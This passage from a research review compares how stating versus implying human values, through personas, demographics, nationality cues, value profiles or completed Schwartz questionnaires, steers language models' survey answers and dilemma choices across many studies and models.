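The anchors usually describe a value without naming it, unlike Abbo and Belpaeme's prompt. The anchor for stimulation is "having an exciting life; having all sorts of new experiences", and the one for tradition is "following cultural family or religious practices". A few nearly name the value, such as "being humble and avoiding public recognition" for humility. The anchors' success is therefore not evidence that the word "tradition" alone would have worked. *Teaching Values to Machines* later varied the label and the description separately.

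Some anchors also resemble items in the questionnaire. The anchor for one kind of conformity is "making sure you never upset or annoy others", and one item measuring it describes a person who thinks it is important "never to annoy anyone". A model could rate that item highly by matching the words. Rozen and colleagues took the anchors from a different questionnaire to avoid direct repetition, and word matching can't easily explain why the scores of neighbouring values also rose. But word matching may still exaggerate the peak at the anchored value.

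### When the identity belongs to a real person

A random surname probably conveys little about a person's values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* used the details of real people instead. The researchers collected PVQ answers, age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation from 959 Americans and chose 152 with very different values. Llama 3.1 8B then gave each of them advice on dilemmas in which two values conflict. A rater model scored the values in the advice, and the researchers correlated the resulting ranking with the user's own ranking of values.

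The correlation was 0.131 with no information about the user and 0.133 with the demographic details. A full list of the user's nineteen priorities, with definitions, raised it to 0.292. The best prompt in this comparison gave only the two values that mattered most to that user in that dilemma, along with any relevant ones to play down, and reached 0.372. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's correlations rose in the same order, from 0.064 to 0.067, 0.214 and 0.354.

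Demographic details were almost useless in this test, even though they included the user's politics. But the test favored stated values, because the researchers took them from the same questionnaire they used to score the advice. The prompt with stated values therefore contained part of the answer, while the demographic details were only loosely related to it. The result is a good reason for developers not to guess a user's values from age and ethnicity, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to an identity that strongly suggested the right values.

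The same work also tested whether naming one value raises others, which the dialogue experiment did not check. When 51 people rated some of the advice on a six-point scale, the two values in the prompt scored 4.62, compared with 4.44 for advice written without them. Ratings for values unrelated to the dilemma were nearly the same, at 3.24 and 3.23, so the effect was specific to the stated values. It was also small enough that a user might not notice it.

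Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, found that demographic details can help more with survey questions. They used 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey on religion, politics, family and work. Seven models answered as each of a thousand respondents, with and without details such as the respondent's age, education and occupation. The details brought five models' answers closer to the respondents' own. The correlation rose from 0.336 to 0.605 for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 0.584 to 0.613 for GPT-5.1, and it fell for the two smallest models.

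Zhong and colleagues argue that the models achieve this by stereotyping. With the details in the prompt, 81 per cent of GPT-5.1's sets of answers were closer to the typical answers of the respondent's group than the respondent's own were. For a randomly chosen member of the same group, the figure would be about 50 per cent. "Stereotyping" may be a harsh word, because anyone who knows only a stranger's age and job does best by guessing near the middle of the group. An identity indicates what a group tends to value, but not how a particular member differs. Spreading the facts over a long chat about careers or investments reduced GPT-5.1's figure to 32 per cent, but its answers then matched the respondents less well than when it had no information about them.

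The way a prompt conveys an identity also affects a model's answers. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same gender, ethnicity or age through a name, a direct statement or a previous conversation. Average answers were similar across these cues, but direct statements produced larger differences between groups. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests this may be because training texts connect phrases like "a Hispanic woman" with stereotypes more directly than they do a surname. Stating an identity explicitly therefore strengthens its effect but doesn't make it a better guide to the person's values.

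### Four ways to mention a country

Nationality is a common identity cue, and researchers can check its effect against large surveys. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They covered thirteen combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and French in Canada. One prompt used only the local language. The others added, in that language, "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan", or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

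They measured two things, both on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance. The shift is the distance between the model's answer under the prompt, R, and its plain answer in English, B. The alignment compares each of these with the answers of real respondents, H:

alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

A positive number means that the prompt brought the model closer to the people it was supposed to resemble, and a negative number means that it moved the model further away. Each cell below gives the shift and then the alignment.

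| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.137, −0.005 | 0.105, −0.010 | 0.128, 0.012 | 0.128, −0.034 |
| "I am from" | 0.166, 0.007 | 0.150, 0.018 | 0.168, 0.038 | 0.169, −0.007 |
| "Answer as if" | 0.193, 0.031 | 0.192, 0.019 | 0.216, 0.059 | 0.216, 0.020 |
| "How would someone answer" | 0.261, 0.073 | 0.209, 0.019 | 0.238, 0.075 | 0.255, 0.034 |

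The shifts were several times larger than the alignment, so much of the movement did not bring the models' answers closer to those of the real respondents. GPT-5.4's plain answers were 0.343 away from the respondents' answers. Asking it to predict their answers closed about a fifth of that gap, and asking it to play a person from the country closed less than a tenth. The prediction prompt moved Claude's answers by 0.209 but brought them only 0.019 closer to the respondents'. Gemini had the best alignment, but it gave a usable answer to only 79 per cent of the prediction questions, compared with 97 per cent for GPT-5.4.

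All three country prompts contain the same hint about values, the name of a country, but they differ in how clearly they state what the model should do with it. "I am from Jordan" contains no request, so a model could reasonably ignore it. For three of the four models, the answers came closer to real ones as the request became clearer. Some of the advantage of "explicit" prompts may therefore come from stating the task explicitly, whether or not they also state a value. Abbo and Belpaeme's prompt both named a value and included an instruction to align the response with it.

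The country hint worked best where national differences are large and well known. Religion was the easiest subject for all four models, and Jordan, Egypt and India were among the countries with the largest gains. Britain, Canada and the United States gained little. Qwen's predictions for those three were worse than its answers without the hint, as about a quarter improved and 40 per cent deteriorated. Trust in institutions was difficult to predict almost everywhere. For example, GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report and overestimated trust among Indians.

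The measure also sets a modest standard. It compares the model's single answer with the population's many answers, so on an ordered scale the best possible answer is the median respondent's. A model could score very well on Jordan without capturing how Jordanians differ from one another.

### Value profiles instead of countries

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, replaced the country in the prompt with the values of people who live there. They turned individual World Values Survey respondents' answers to ten questions into short sentences beginning with "You". Political scientists use these questions to place countries on a map whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Twelve models then answered other survey questions as each of these people, and the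 researchers averaged the answers to predict the national result.

With value profiles, the average error was 10.8 per cent of the answer scale, or about one point on a scale from 1 to 10. The error was 13.8 per cent with demographic details, 15.4 with only the country, and 16.4 when the models answered as a typical human. All twelve models had a lower error with the value profiles than with the country prompt. The profiles helped most where the error had been largest. For Ghana, the error fell from 17.4 per cent with the country prompt to 12.1, and for the United Kingdom from 11.7 to 8.6. For Iceland, mentioning only the country raised the error to 15.7 per cent, from 12.5 when the prompt mentioned nothing.

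Adding nationality to demographic details made a large difference, but adding it to a value profile made only a modest one, apparently because the profile already contained most of the information that the country's name provides. As in the advice experiment, the profiles have an advantage because they contain a person's answers to questions related to the ones the model must predict. For example, someone's view of homosexuality is a good clue to their view of divorce. The results also concern national averages, and Abels and colleagues warn that they don't imply accurate predictions for individuals.

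Abels and colleagues had a language model write the sentences in several ways, and errors were smaller when the wording guarded against unwanted conclusions. For instance, a sentence about opposing homosexuality should not lead the model to treat the person as conservative about everything. In the anchoring result, Rozen and colleagues stated one value and the models filled in the rest from what usually goes with it. The human-like circle depends on this kind of inference, but it produces mistakes about a particular person because few people are typical in every respect.

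Other parts of the prompt mattered less. Abels and colleagues tried about fifteen instructions for playing a person from a given country, and which one they used had only a modest effect. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the large differences between prompts that Wedgwood and colleagues found, since all of these instructions clearly told the model to answer as such a person or predict their answers.

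Simulated populations were still too uniform, even with value profiles. Abels and colleagues corrected this after the models had answered. If a model gives probability pₖ to answer k, which has the number rₖ on the scale, they replace it with

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) · exp(β rₖ)

A T above 1 spreads the probability over more answers, and β keeps the average answer the same. With this correction, the spread of answers was much closer to that of real respondents than with the prompts alone.

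One of their comparisons comes closer to a fair test of stating against implying than any of the identity experiments. They gave the models the same ten survey answers, either as sentences describing the person or as raw questions and answers from which to infer what the person was like. The descriptions produced substantially smaller errors, but they also had the benefit of the added safeguards, so explicitness alone may not explain the advantage.

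In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), by contrast, a model wrote a description of a person's values from examples of that person's judgments. In four of five datasets, these descriptions predicted further judgments better than demographic details did. In the four large datasets, they kept over 70 per cent of the useful information in the examples, which means the examples themselves were still the better guide. Whether leaving out the rest helps or hurts seems to depend on how well the model can use the raw examples.

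## A value's name, its description and a filled-in questionnaire compared in seven models

A list of surnames gives few hints about values, so outperforming it is weak evidence that stating values helps. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera used more informative implicit prompts, which were Portrait Values Questionnaires that models had completed while playing people who hold a given value. The stated and implied prompts cover the same ten values, which make up the whole of Schwartz's circle, so this is the most direct comparison of the two approaches.

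### One value in three forms

The stated version is two sentences long. For power, it begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then mentions status, prestige and control over people and resources. The other nine prompts follow the same pattern, with descriptions close to Schwartz's definitions. Each prompt contains both the name of a value and its description.

The implied version replaces both sentences with the PVQ's 40 portraits and the ratings that a value-prompted model gave them. A model prompted with "power", for example, would presumably give high ratings to people who want to be in charge and lower ones to people who care about nature. A third condition includes both the two sentences and the completed questionnaire.

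The questionnaire shows the respondent's priorities among all ten values, while the two sentences mention only one. But if a model playing a traditional person rates the tradition portraits no higher than the others, its completed questionnaire gives no sign that the person values tradition.

### Matching the links between values and behaviour

The outcome is not how often a target value appears, but whether values and behaviours go together in the model's answers as they do in people's. Let h(v, b) be the correlation between value v and behaviour b among people, and m(v, b) the same correlation among simulated respondents. The score is

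score = 100 × the correlation between m(v, b) and h(v, b), over all pairs of v and b

One questionnaire, for instance, asks about donations to nine kinds of causes, so there are ninety pairs of a cause and one of the ten values. Suppose that among people, giving to environmental groups correlates with universalism at 0.3, with security at 0 and with power at −0.2. A model with correlations of 0.6, 0 and −0.4 would get a perfect score on these three pairs, although its correlations are twice as strong. Adding 0.1 to each of them wouldn't change the score. A score of 60 therefore means that the model's pattern of correlations is roughly right, not that the model behaves like a person 60 per cent of the time.

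The simulated respondents are copies of one model with different values in the prompt. Yehudai and colleagues set the share of respondents with each value from an estimate of how many people hold it as their dominant value. About 53 per cent of people have no single dominant value, and the model without a value prompt represents them. The model answers the PVQ and the behaviour questionnaires independently, so only the prompt connects a respondent's values with its behaviour.

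The last column below gives the average score of the seven models when the prompt states the value.

| Questionnaire | What the respondent reports | Human sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity game | Whether to keep 15 shekels, or give them up so that a partner and a charity get 15 each | 46 Israeli business students | 77.7 |
| Everyday behaviour | How often they did each of 85 things in the past year | Adults and students in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States | 72.5 |
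| Big Five | How well 60 statements describe their personality | 246 Israeli psychology students | 64.4 |
| Donations | How likely they are to give to each of nine kinds of causes | 1,318 Australian and American donors | 45.2 |
| Prosocialness | How often they help, share and comfort, in 16 items | 585 young Italian adults | 39.1 |

All these outcomes are questionnaire answers, including those the paper calls behaviour. The Big Five inventory measures personality, and the everyday questionnaire asks about the past year, which the model did not live through. The charity game is the closest to a real decision, but the model has no money to lose. The human correlations for the game come from only 46 students, so each has a standard error of about 0.15. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that language models' questionnaire answers can differ from their behaviour.

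A model's result can also depend on the questionnaire. With the value stated, Llama-3-8B scored 74.4 on everyday behaviour, third-best of the seven models, but −4.1 on prosocialness. A researcher who used only the prosocialness scale would have concluded that the prompt produced nothing like the human pattern.

### Three models produce nearly all of the gap

The models were Google's Flan-T5-XXL, Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The scores below are averages over the five questionnaires.

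| Model | Value stated | Value implied | Both | Stated minus implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 61.8 | 18.2 | 55.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.4 | 16.8 | 41.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.9 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 32.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 51.1 | 47.5 | 54.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.5 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 62.9 | 61.2 | 65.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.6 | 67.6 | 67.9 | −2.0 |
| **Average** | 59.0 | 41.5 | 55.6 | 17.5 |

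On average, models score 17.5 points higher when the prompt states the value than when it implies it, but no single model has a gap close to that size. Flan-T5-XXL, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3-8B average 56 with the stated value and 18 with the implied one. The other four average 61 with the stated value and 59 with the implied one. The first three models account for 94 per cent of the total difference, and the median gap is only 3.6 points.

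The same split appears when the prompt contains both the statement and the questionnaire. Adding the questionnaire to the statement raises scores by two to three points for Mixtral, Llama-3-70B and the two GPT-OSS models. It lowers them by 6 points for Flan-T5-XXL, 14 for Llama-3-8B and 15 for Qwen3-235B. In these last three models, the questionnaire interfered with an instruction that worked well without it. If they had ignored the questionnaire, their scores would have stayed the same.

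The small differences are less reliable than the large ones. Yehudai and colleagues tested whether the scores differ from zero but not whether two kinds of prompt differ from each other, so GPT-OSS-120B's two-point advantage for the implied value is best treated as a tie. They also recalculated the scores with equal numbers of respondents for each value. The gaps kept the same direction in all seven models, and the averages barely changed, to 59.8, 42.2 and 56.4, so the mix of simulated people is unlikely to explain the gaps. This check did not include new models or questionnaires.

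### Seven studies of one model each

Researchers who ran this experiment carefully on only one of the seven models could have reached any of three conclusions, each correct for the model they tested. Those testing Flan-T5-XXL, Qwen3-235B or Llama-3-8B would have reported that stating a value works far better than implying it, and advised developers to keep completed questionnaires out of their prompts. Those testing Mixtral, Llama-3-70B or GPT-OSS-20B would have found a slight advantage for the stated value and recommended using both. Those testing GPT-OSS-120B would have reported that a model infers values from a questionnaire at least as well as it follows a statement.

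Even two models from the same company and generation can lead to different conclusions. The gap is 32.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but 1.7 points in the 70-billion-parameter one. A group that tested only the smaller model because it is cheaper to run would have published the opposite advice from a group that tested only the larger one.

Testing a few more models helps a lot with this problem, which more data from one model doesn't solve. Of the 21 pairs among these seven models, 9 consist of two models from the same side of the split, so researchers who tested two models would miss it 43 per cent of the time. With three models they would miss it in 5 of the 35 trios, or 14 per cent of the time. These figures assume that researchers choose at random from a set like this one. In practice they often choose models of similar size, which makes the split easier to miss.

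### Do stronger models take hints better?

Yehudai and colleagues conclude that "stronger models were better at using implicit value cues". Their results agree with this within model families, where the implied score rises from 18.4 to 61.2 between the two Llama models and from 60.9 to 67.6 between the two GPT-OSS models.

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the Llama result. The study used the real answers of 192 members of the Swiss parliament to a voting-advice questionnaire. It gave models one politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 political questions, on matters such as the retirement age, and had them predict that person's answer to a question about values. One of the seven value questions was whether innocent people have anything to fear from state security measures.

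Llama 3.1 predicted 64.1 per cent of the answers correctly with 8 billion parameters, 83.9 per cent with 70 billion and 88.8 per cent with 405 billion. Always guessing the more common answer to each question would have been right 61.6 per cent of the time, so the smallest model gained very little from the 60 answers. Size wasn't enough by itself, since the 70-billion version without instruction tuning (the further training that teaches a model to follow requests) predicted only 54.5 per cent correctly, which is below the 61.6 per cent baseline.

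Qwen3-235B doesn't fit the pattern. It is the largest of the seven models and is instruction-tuned. According to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, the instruction-tuned version had the best results on 14 of 25 benchmarks in a comparison with other models that don't reason at length before answering, including GPT-4o. Yet its implied score of 16.8 is the lowest. Mixtral is a smaller exception in the other direction. Its stated score is almost as low as Llama-3-8B's, but its score barely dropped when it had to infer the value. General ability is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular model will pick up values from a questionnaire.

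Qwen's figures are in some doubt because the paper gives two different average scores for it with the stated value and doesn't explain the difference. The score is 68.0 in the main results, the highest of the seven models, but 56.4 in the comparison of prompts. Llama-3-8B has a smaller discrepancy in the opposite direction, with 45.8 in the main results and 50.9 in the comparison, and the other five models' figures agree to within a point. If 68.0 is right, Qwen's gap is 51 points instead of 40. If something went wrong in Qwen's runs for this comparison, its implied score may be wrong too. Leaving Qwen out lowers the average gap to 13.8 points, and Flan-T5-XXL and Llama-3-8B still account for over 90 per cent of it, so the split between models doesn't depend on Qwen.

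### Why a completed questionnaire might fail

A model could infer the respondent's values correctly without treating the questionnaire as a cue to continue answering as that respondent. Similarly, Wedgwood and colleagues found that "I am from Jordan" had less effect than a request to answer like a Jordanian. This can't be the whole explanation, because the combined prompt tells the model whom to imagine, and the questionnaire still lowered three models' scores.

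Another possibility is that a long series of ratings disrupts the answers that follow, whatever values the ratings express. A model might copy the pattern of numbers, for example. Haller and colleagues saw an extreme case in OLMo, a small open model. Before instruction tuning, it answered "no" to all 1,222 of their test questions, but it stopped doing so when they gave it fewer examples.

Shuffling the ratings among the portraits would help distinguish these explanations. A model should lose most of its score if it uses the ratings as evidence of someone's values, but give much the same answers as before if it only copies numbers. Haller and colleagues ran a similar control, replacing the politicians' answers with random ones. The layout of the completed PVQ may also matter, but Yehudai and colleagues don't print it.

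A developer who has a user's questionnaire can also avoid the problem by turning it into stated values. The prompts with two stated values in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* work this way. A language model first rates how relevant each of Schwartz's nineteen values is to the user's question, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then multiplies this rating by the user's own score for the value, which is positive if the value matters more to them than their average and negative if it matters less:

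sᵥ = uᵥ · rᵥ

The two values with the highest products go into the prompt with short definitions. Suppose the user with the start-up offer scores 1.2 on security, 0.5 on achievement, −0.8 on stimulation and 0.9 on benevolence. The first three values are fully relevant to the question, but benevolence isn't relevant at all, so the products are 1.2, 0.5, −0.8 and 0. The prompt therefore includes security and achievement. It also includes an instruction to give less weight to stimulation, which is relevant but unimportant to this user. Removing that instruction made the advice fit users' values less well.

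This way, a simple calculation does the inference instead of the model that gives the advice. That could especially help small models, and one of the two models in the advice experiment was Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the Llama-3-8B that did badly with completed questionnaires. The experiment didn't include a prompt with the raw questionnaire, so it didn't directly measure how much the calculation helps.

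### The name without its description

All the stated scores so far come from prompts with both a name and a description. Yehudai and colleagues also tried the name alone on Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-235B and the two GPT-OSS models. They then examined the value structure in the PVQ answers.

In Schwartz's theory, openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). A human-like value structure should therefore show negative correlations between opposing groups. The models' answers showed these correlations with the full prompts, but only partly with the name alone. The paper concludes that a name can steer a model but is "less robust in inducing coherent value structure behavior".

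This evidence is weaker than the comparison of stated and implied values, because the researchers judged it by eye from correlation charts. They report no value-behaviour scores for the name alone, so it isn't clear how much the average of 59.0 depends on the descriptions.

The finding is still compatible with Abbo and Belpaeme's, since naming a value can make a model express it more often without making it express the opposing values less often. Rozen and colleagues' value anchors mostly described values without naming them and did produce a human-like structure, so the description probably contributes more to that structure than the name does.

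One likely reason is that Schwartz's labels are partly technical. "Universalism" is rare in everyday English, and "security" could refer to locks or passwords. The description of security in the full prompt mentions family, social order and even returning favours, which few readers would guess from the word.

### Earlier tests of bare names

Moore and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic about value names. They added the name of a value to questions from the 21-item PVQ and measured how much the answers changed. If the models understood the names, adding "universalism" should change the answer to a universalism question more than adding an unrelated name does. Instead, unrelated names generally had the larger effect, and they concluded that models "were not steerable to these values".

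Their measure makes this result hard to interpret. For each name, they took the model's most probable answer with the name in the prompt and calculated how much the name had raised that answer's probability. This records the size of a change but not whether it goes in the expected direction. Suppose the probability that a model answers "very much like me" to a universalism portrait is 0.90, and naming universalism raises it to 0.95, a change of 0.05. Naming power instead makes "not like me" the most probable answer and raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.60, a change of 0.58. Power would rank far above universalism, even though both changes are in the direction Schwartz's theory predicts. The result does show that a relevant name often changes little, perhaps because the model was already likely to give an answer that agreed with the portrait.

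Research on personality has compared names and descriptions more directly. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) proposed three prompts for the Big Five traits. The hypothesis was that several short sentences would work better than a single instruction. One prompt only names the trait, another lists words that psychologists associate with it, and the third contains a short portrait that the model writes from those words. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) compared these prompts with its own on Alpaca 7B, an early open model. The model answered a 1,000-item personality questionnaire that scores each trait from 1 to 5.

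| Prompt | Extraversion | Average of five traits |
|---|---|---|
| No personality prompt | 3.89 | 3.61 |
| Trait name alone | 2.85 | 3.03 |
| Three keywords | 3.03 | 3.14 |
| Portrait written by the model | 3.86 | 3.40 |
| Short definition with a rating of 100 out of 100 | 4.37 | 3.92 |

The name alone gave the lowest average and lowered the score for all five traits compared with no personality prompt. The portrait scored higher than the name on four traits, but its average was still below the unprompted average. Only Cho and Cheong's own prompts raised the average, and those also state how strong the trait should be, so the gain can't be attributed to the definition alone. No prompt raised neuroticism above its unprompted score. Cho and Cheong suggest that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety or anger.

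A longer description doesn't always work better than a short one. Cho and Cheong also gave three newer models random trait scores to imitate, with either a brief description of each trait or a detailed one covering its six components. Phi-4 and a Mistral model came closer to the assigned scores with the brief version, while Llama 3 8B did better with the detailed one.

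## Ten models given personas and value statements in value conflicts

In a questionnaire, a model can give both security and stimulation the highest rating, but a dilemma forces it to prioritize one. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 36 dilemmas between opposed values. The models answered each dilemma without a persona, as a person who favored one side, and as a person who favored the other.

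### Thirty-six dilemmas

The dilemmas cover twelve pairs of values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Four pairs set power or achievement against universalism or benevolence. Six set self-direction or stimulation against security, conformity or tradition, and two set hedonism against conformity and tradition. Each pair has a public, a professional and a personal dilemma. In one, an upstream country plans a water project that would let it dominate its region but devastate ecosystems downstream (power against universalism). In another, an athlete is about to break a world record when a rival collapses (achievement against benevolence). GPT-4o wrote five versions of each dilemma with different details, so the athlete might be running a marathon or sailing round the world.

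Without a persona, the model reads the dilemma and writes what the people in it should do and why. With a persona, it must take the role of a particular person and propose advice or a decision. For the water project, that person is either a national strategist or an international environmentalist. The strategist is the favourable persona when the researchers score power, and the rival persona when they score universalism.

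GPT-4o also rated each answer from 1 to 6 on how much its author resembled someone for whom the value is a core guiding principle. Zhang and colleagues then subtracted each model's average rating, so a score of 0 is average for that model. In a check on 150 answers, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with those of three human raters, about the same as the correlation among the human raters (0.76).

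### The expected order in 93 of 100 cases

If personas work, a value should score highest with its favourable persona, lower with no persona and lowest with the rival persona. Ten models and ten values make 100 combinations, and 93 of them had this order. Four had a tie between two neighbouring conditions, and three had a small reversal of at most 0.17. By chance, about 17 combinations would have had the expected order. In the published scores, the value scored higher with the favourable persona than with the rival persona in all 100 combinations.

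Four of the seven exceptions involve universalism, which the models expressed about as strongly without a persona as with a favourable one. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the published scores.

| Value | Score without a persona | Rise with favourable persona | Fall with rival persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | −1.69 | 3.03 | 0.17 |
| Hedonism | −1.41 | 2.13 | 0.38 |
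| Achievement | −0.66 | 2.06 | 0.39 |
| Stimulation | −0.56 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| Tradition | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| Conformity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.80 |
| Self-direction | 1.30 | 0.55 | 1.63 |
| Security | 1.85 | 0.45 | 1.13 |
| Universalism | 1.90 | 0.08 | 2.72 |
| Benevolence | 2.07 | 0.22 | 2.66 |

The less a model expressed a value by default, the more the favourable persona raised it. The correlation between the first two columns of numbers is −0.98, even stronger than the similar relation in Abbo and Belpaeme's dialogue experiment. Self-direction gained the most in that experiment but ranks seventh here, where it had much less room to rise.

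The count of 93 makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. Every persona answer counts twice. The strategist's answer, for example, is used as both a high score for power and a low one for universalism. The strict order can also depend on a very small difference in scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −1.95 for power without a persona and −1.98 with the rival one, and a one-point change in one of thirty ratings would produce that gap.

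### Do the personas name the value?

Zhang and colleagues print four of their personas. The strategist's description, "focused on maximizing state power and resource control", contains the name of its value. The other three only imply theirs. The environmentalist is "advocating for ecological justice", one athlete is "focused on legacy and records", and the other is "prioritizing human compassion over victory". If these four are typical, most of the personas are implicit conditioning, and the experiment is strong evidence that implicit conditioning can reliably steer models in the intended direction.

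The four personas give strong hints, though, because each states what the person wants, which a surname or an age does not. The compassionate athlete's description makes it almost obvious whether to stop for the rival. The personas are therefore more like Rozen and colleagues' value anchors than like the description of Marta, whose values the model has to infer from her savings account and her reading of contracts. This may be why all ten models responded to the personas, whereas three of the seven models in *Teaching Values to Machines* did badly with completed questionnaires.

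The scoring may also exaggerate the effect. The judge is instructed to begin by analysing the persona and arguments in the text, so an answer that opens with "As a national strategist" could earn points for power from that phrase alone. The scores don't record whether the answer approved or rejected the water project.

Two of the models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, were also explicitly instructed to act as someone whose worldview and decisions are "strictly governed by a single supreme principle", followed by a value's name and definition. The stated value then ranked first of the ten in all 20 cases. It had already ranked first in two of them, but power rose from ninth place in one model and tenth in the other. The paper reports only ranks for this prompt, so the size of its effect can't be compared with that of the personas. The instruction is also much more forceful than a value's name alone.

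### Praise and criticism of a named value

Another test names the target value but contains no dilemma. One version of the prompt mentions people who think it essential to prioritise the value, and asks the model to assess this view and discuss the value's benefits. The other mentions critics who think prioritising it can cause harm, and asks about its downsides. The judge rated each answer from −2 (strong rejection of the value) to 2 (strong defence). The test therefore measured what models wrote about a value, so it cannot show whether praise or criticism changed their choices.

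After criticism, the average attitude was negative in all ten models for stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition. For self-direction and universalism, no model's average was below zero, and the overall averages were 0.57 and 0.79. For security and for benevolence, five models averaged below zero and five at or above it. After praise, most values had positive averages, but power and conformity were still just below zero, at −0.06 and −0.11.

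Zhang and colleagues describe the four values that held up better under criticism as "comparatively protected". But a model that lists downsides on request is following instructions, so a negative rating is weak evidence that it has given up a value. Answers that went against the request are more informative. Models wrote in defense of universalism when the prompt asked for its downsides, and gave power only faint praise when the prompt asked for its benefits. Yet personas raised power more than any other value. Evidently, models can write as someone who seeks power without praising power when they discuss it directly.

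Another prompt does require a choice between the two values in a dilemma. It names both, forbids compromise and warns that any delay will bring "total systemic failure". Under this prompt, all ten models gave security higher priority and hedonism lower priority than they did in the ordinary dilemmas. But the prompt doesn't favour either value, so the shift reflects how models respond to an emergency, not how they respond when a developer names the value they should follow.

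### Moore's earlier models and Hyland's single model

In 2024, Moore and colleagues found little evidence that naming a value could steer models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o and Llama 3 did slightly better in Chinese and German than in English, but no model did much better than chance.

This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and the measure ignored the direction of a change. Moore and colleagues wrote that models might encode values in a way their test had not measured. Their negative result was similar across several models and languages, but that agreement does not rule out a flaw in the measure, because all the models were tested with it.

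Hyland and colleagues found the opposite in one model, GPT-4o mini, using the revised 57-item PVQ. Their prompts name a value and add three descriptive terms, as in "an individual who values power, characterised by dominance, riches, certainty". They tested each of the ten values with this prompt and with a reversed one describing a person who does not value it. Compared with a neutral persona, every persona that held a value raised the scores for that value, and every reversed persona lowered them.

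The descriptive terms came partly from an automatic search for related words, and some are strange. The hedonist is "characterised by moral philosophy, ethical motive, sexual activity", and the person who does not value power by "weakness, knowledge, fairy". Hedonism scores still rose sharply, which suggests that the value's name caused much of the increase. A bad description can also distort the ratings. When the model played someone who does not value achievement and is "incapable" and "stupid", it gave almost every portrait one of the lowest ratings.

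In a comparison with people, the personas did worst on security. The persona that valued security scored below the human median on societal security, and the persona that did not value it scored above the human median on personal security. Both had moved in the right direction from the model's own baseline, but not far enough to cross the human median.

The statistics in this experiment look overwhelming. For tradition, the test statistic against the neutral persona is 155, where anything above about 3 would count as significant. For two sets of n runs with means m₁ and m₂ and a typical spread of s, it is

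t = (m₁ − m₂) / (s · √(2/n))

With 300 runs of each prompt, a t of 155 means the averages are almost 13 standard deviations apart, partly because a model's answers vary so little from run to run. Four times as many runs would double t without making the effect larger. Hyland and colleagues list their reliance on GPT-4o mini as a main limitation and call for replication with more models.

### What agreement between models adds

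The ten-model experiment provides some of that replication, though with different prompts and a different measure. It makes it implausible that the effect of personas is limited to one company's product. The effect has the same direction across the models, but its size varies. The table below gives each model's average gap between the favourable and the rival persona over all ten values, calculated from the same published scores. The last column shows how strongly each model expressed power when its persona favoured power.

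| Model | Values in strict order | Average gap between personas | Power with favourable persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 3.57 | 2.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 3.49 | 2.42 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 10 | 3.15 | 2.21 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8 | 2.76 | 2.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 | 2.62 | 1.82 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 10 | 2.59 | 2.10 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 10 | 1.99 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 1.93 | 0.70 |
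| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 1.31 | −0.42 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 7 | 1.24 | −0.59 |

GPT-5.6 Sol moved in the right direction every time and had the second-smallest gap. Qwen3-Max moved in the right direction with two exceptions, but its gap was more than twice as large. Even when given the persona of a strategist who wants to maximise state power, GPT-5.6 Sol expressed power less than it expressed the average value. A developer who knew only that both models usually move in the right direction might expect similar advice from them and get very different answers.

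Ten models are also fewer than ten independent tests. These come from six companies, four of which supplied two models each, and all of them learned from overlapping collections of text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such overlap can matter. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and a majority of 100 people determined the right answer. If φ is the average correlation between two models' mistakes, k models are worth about

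k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

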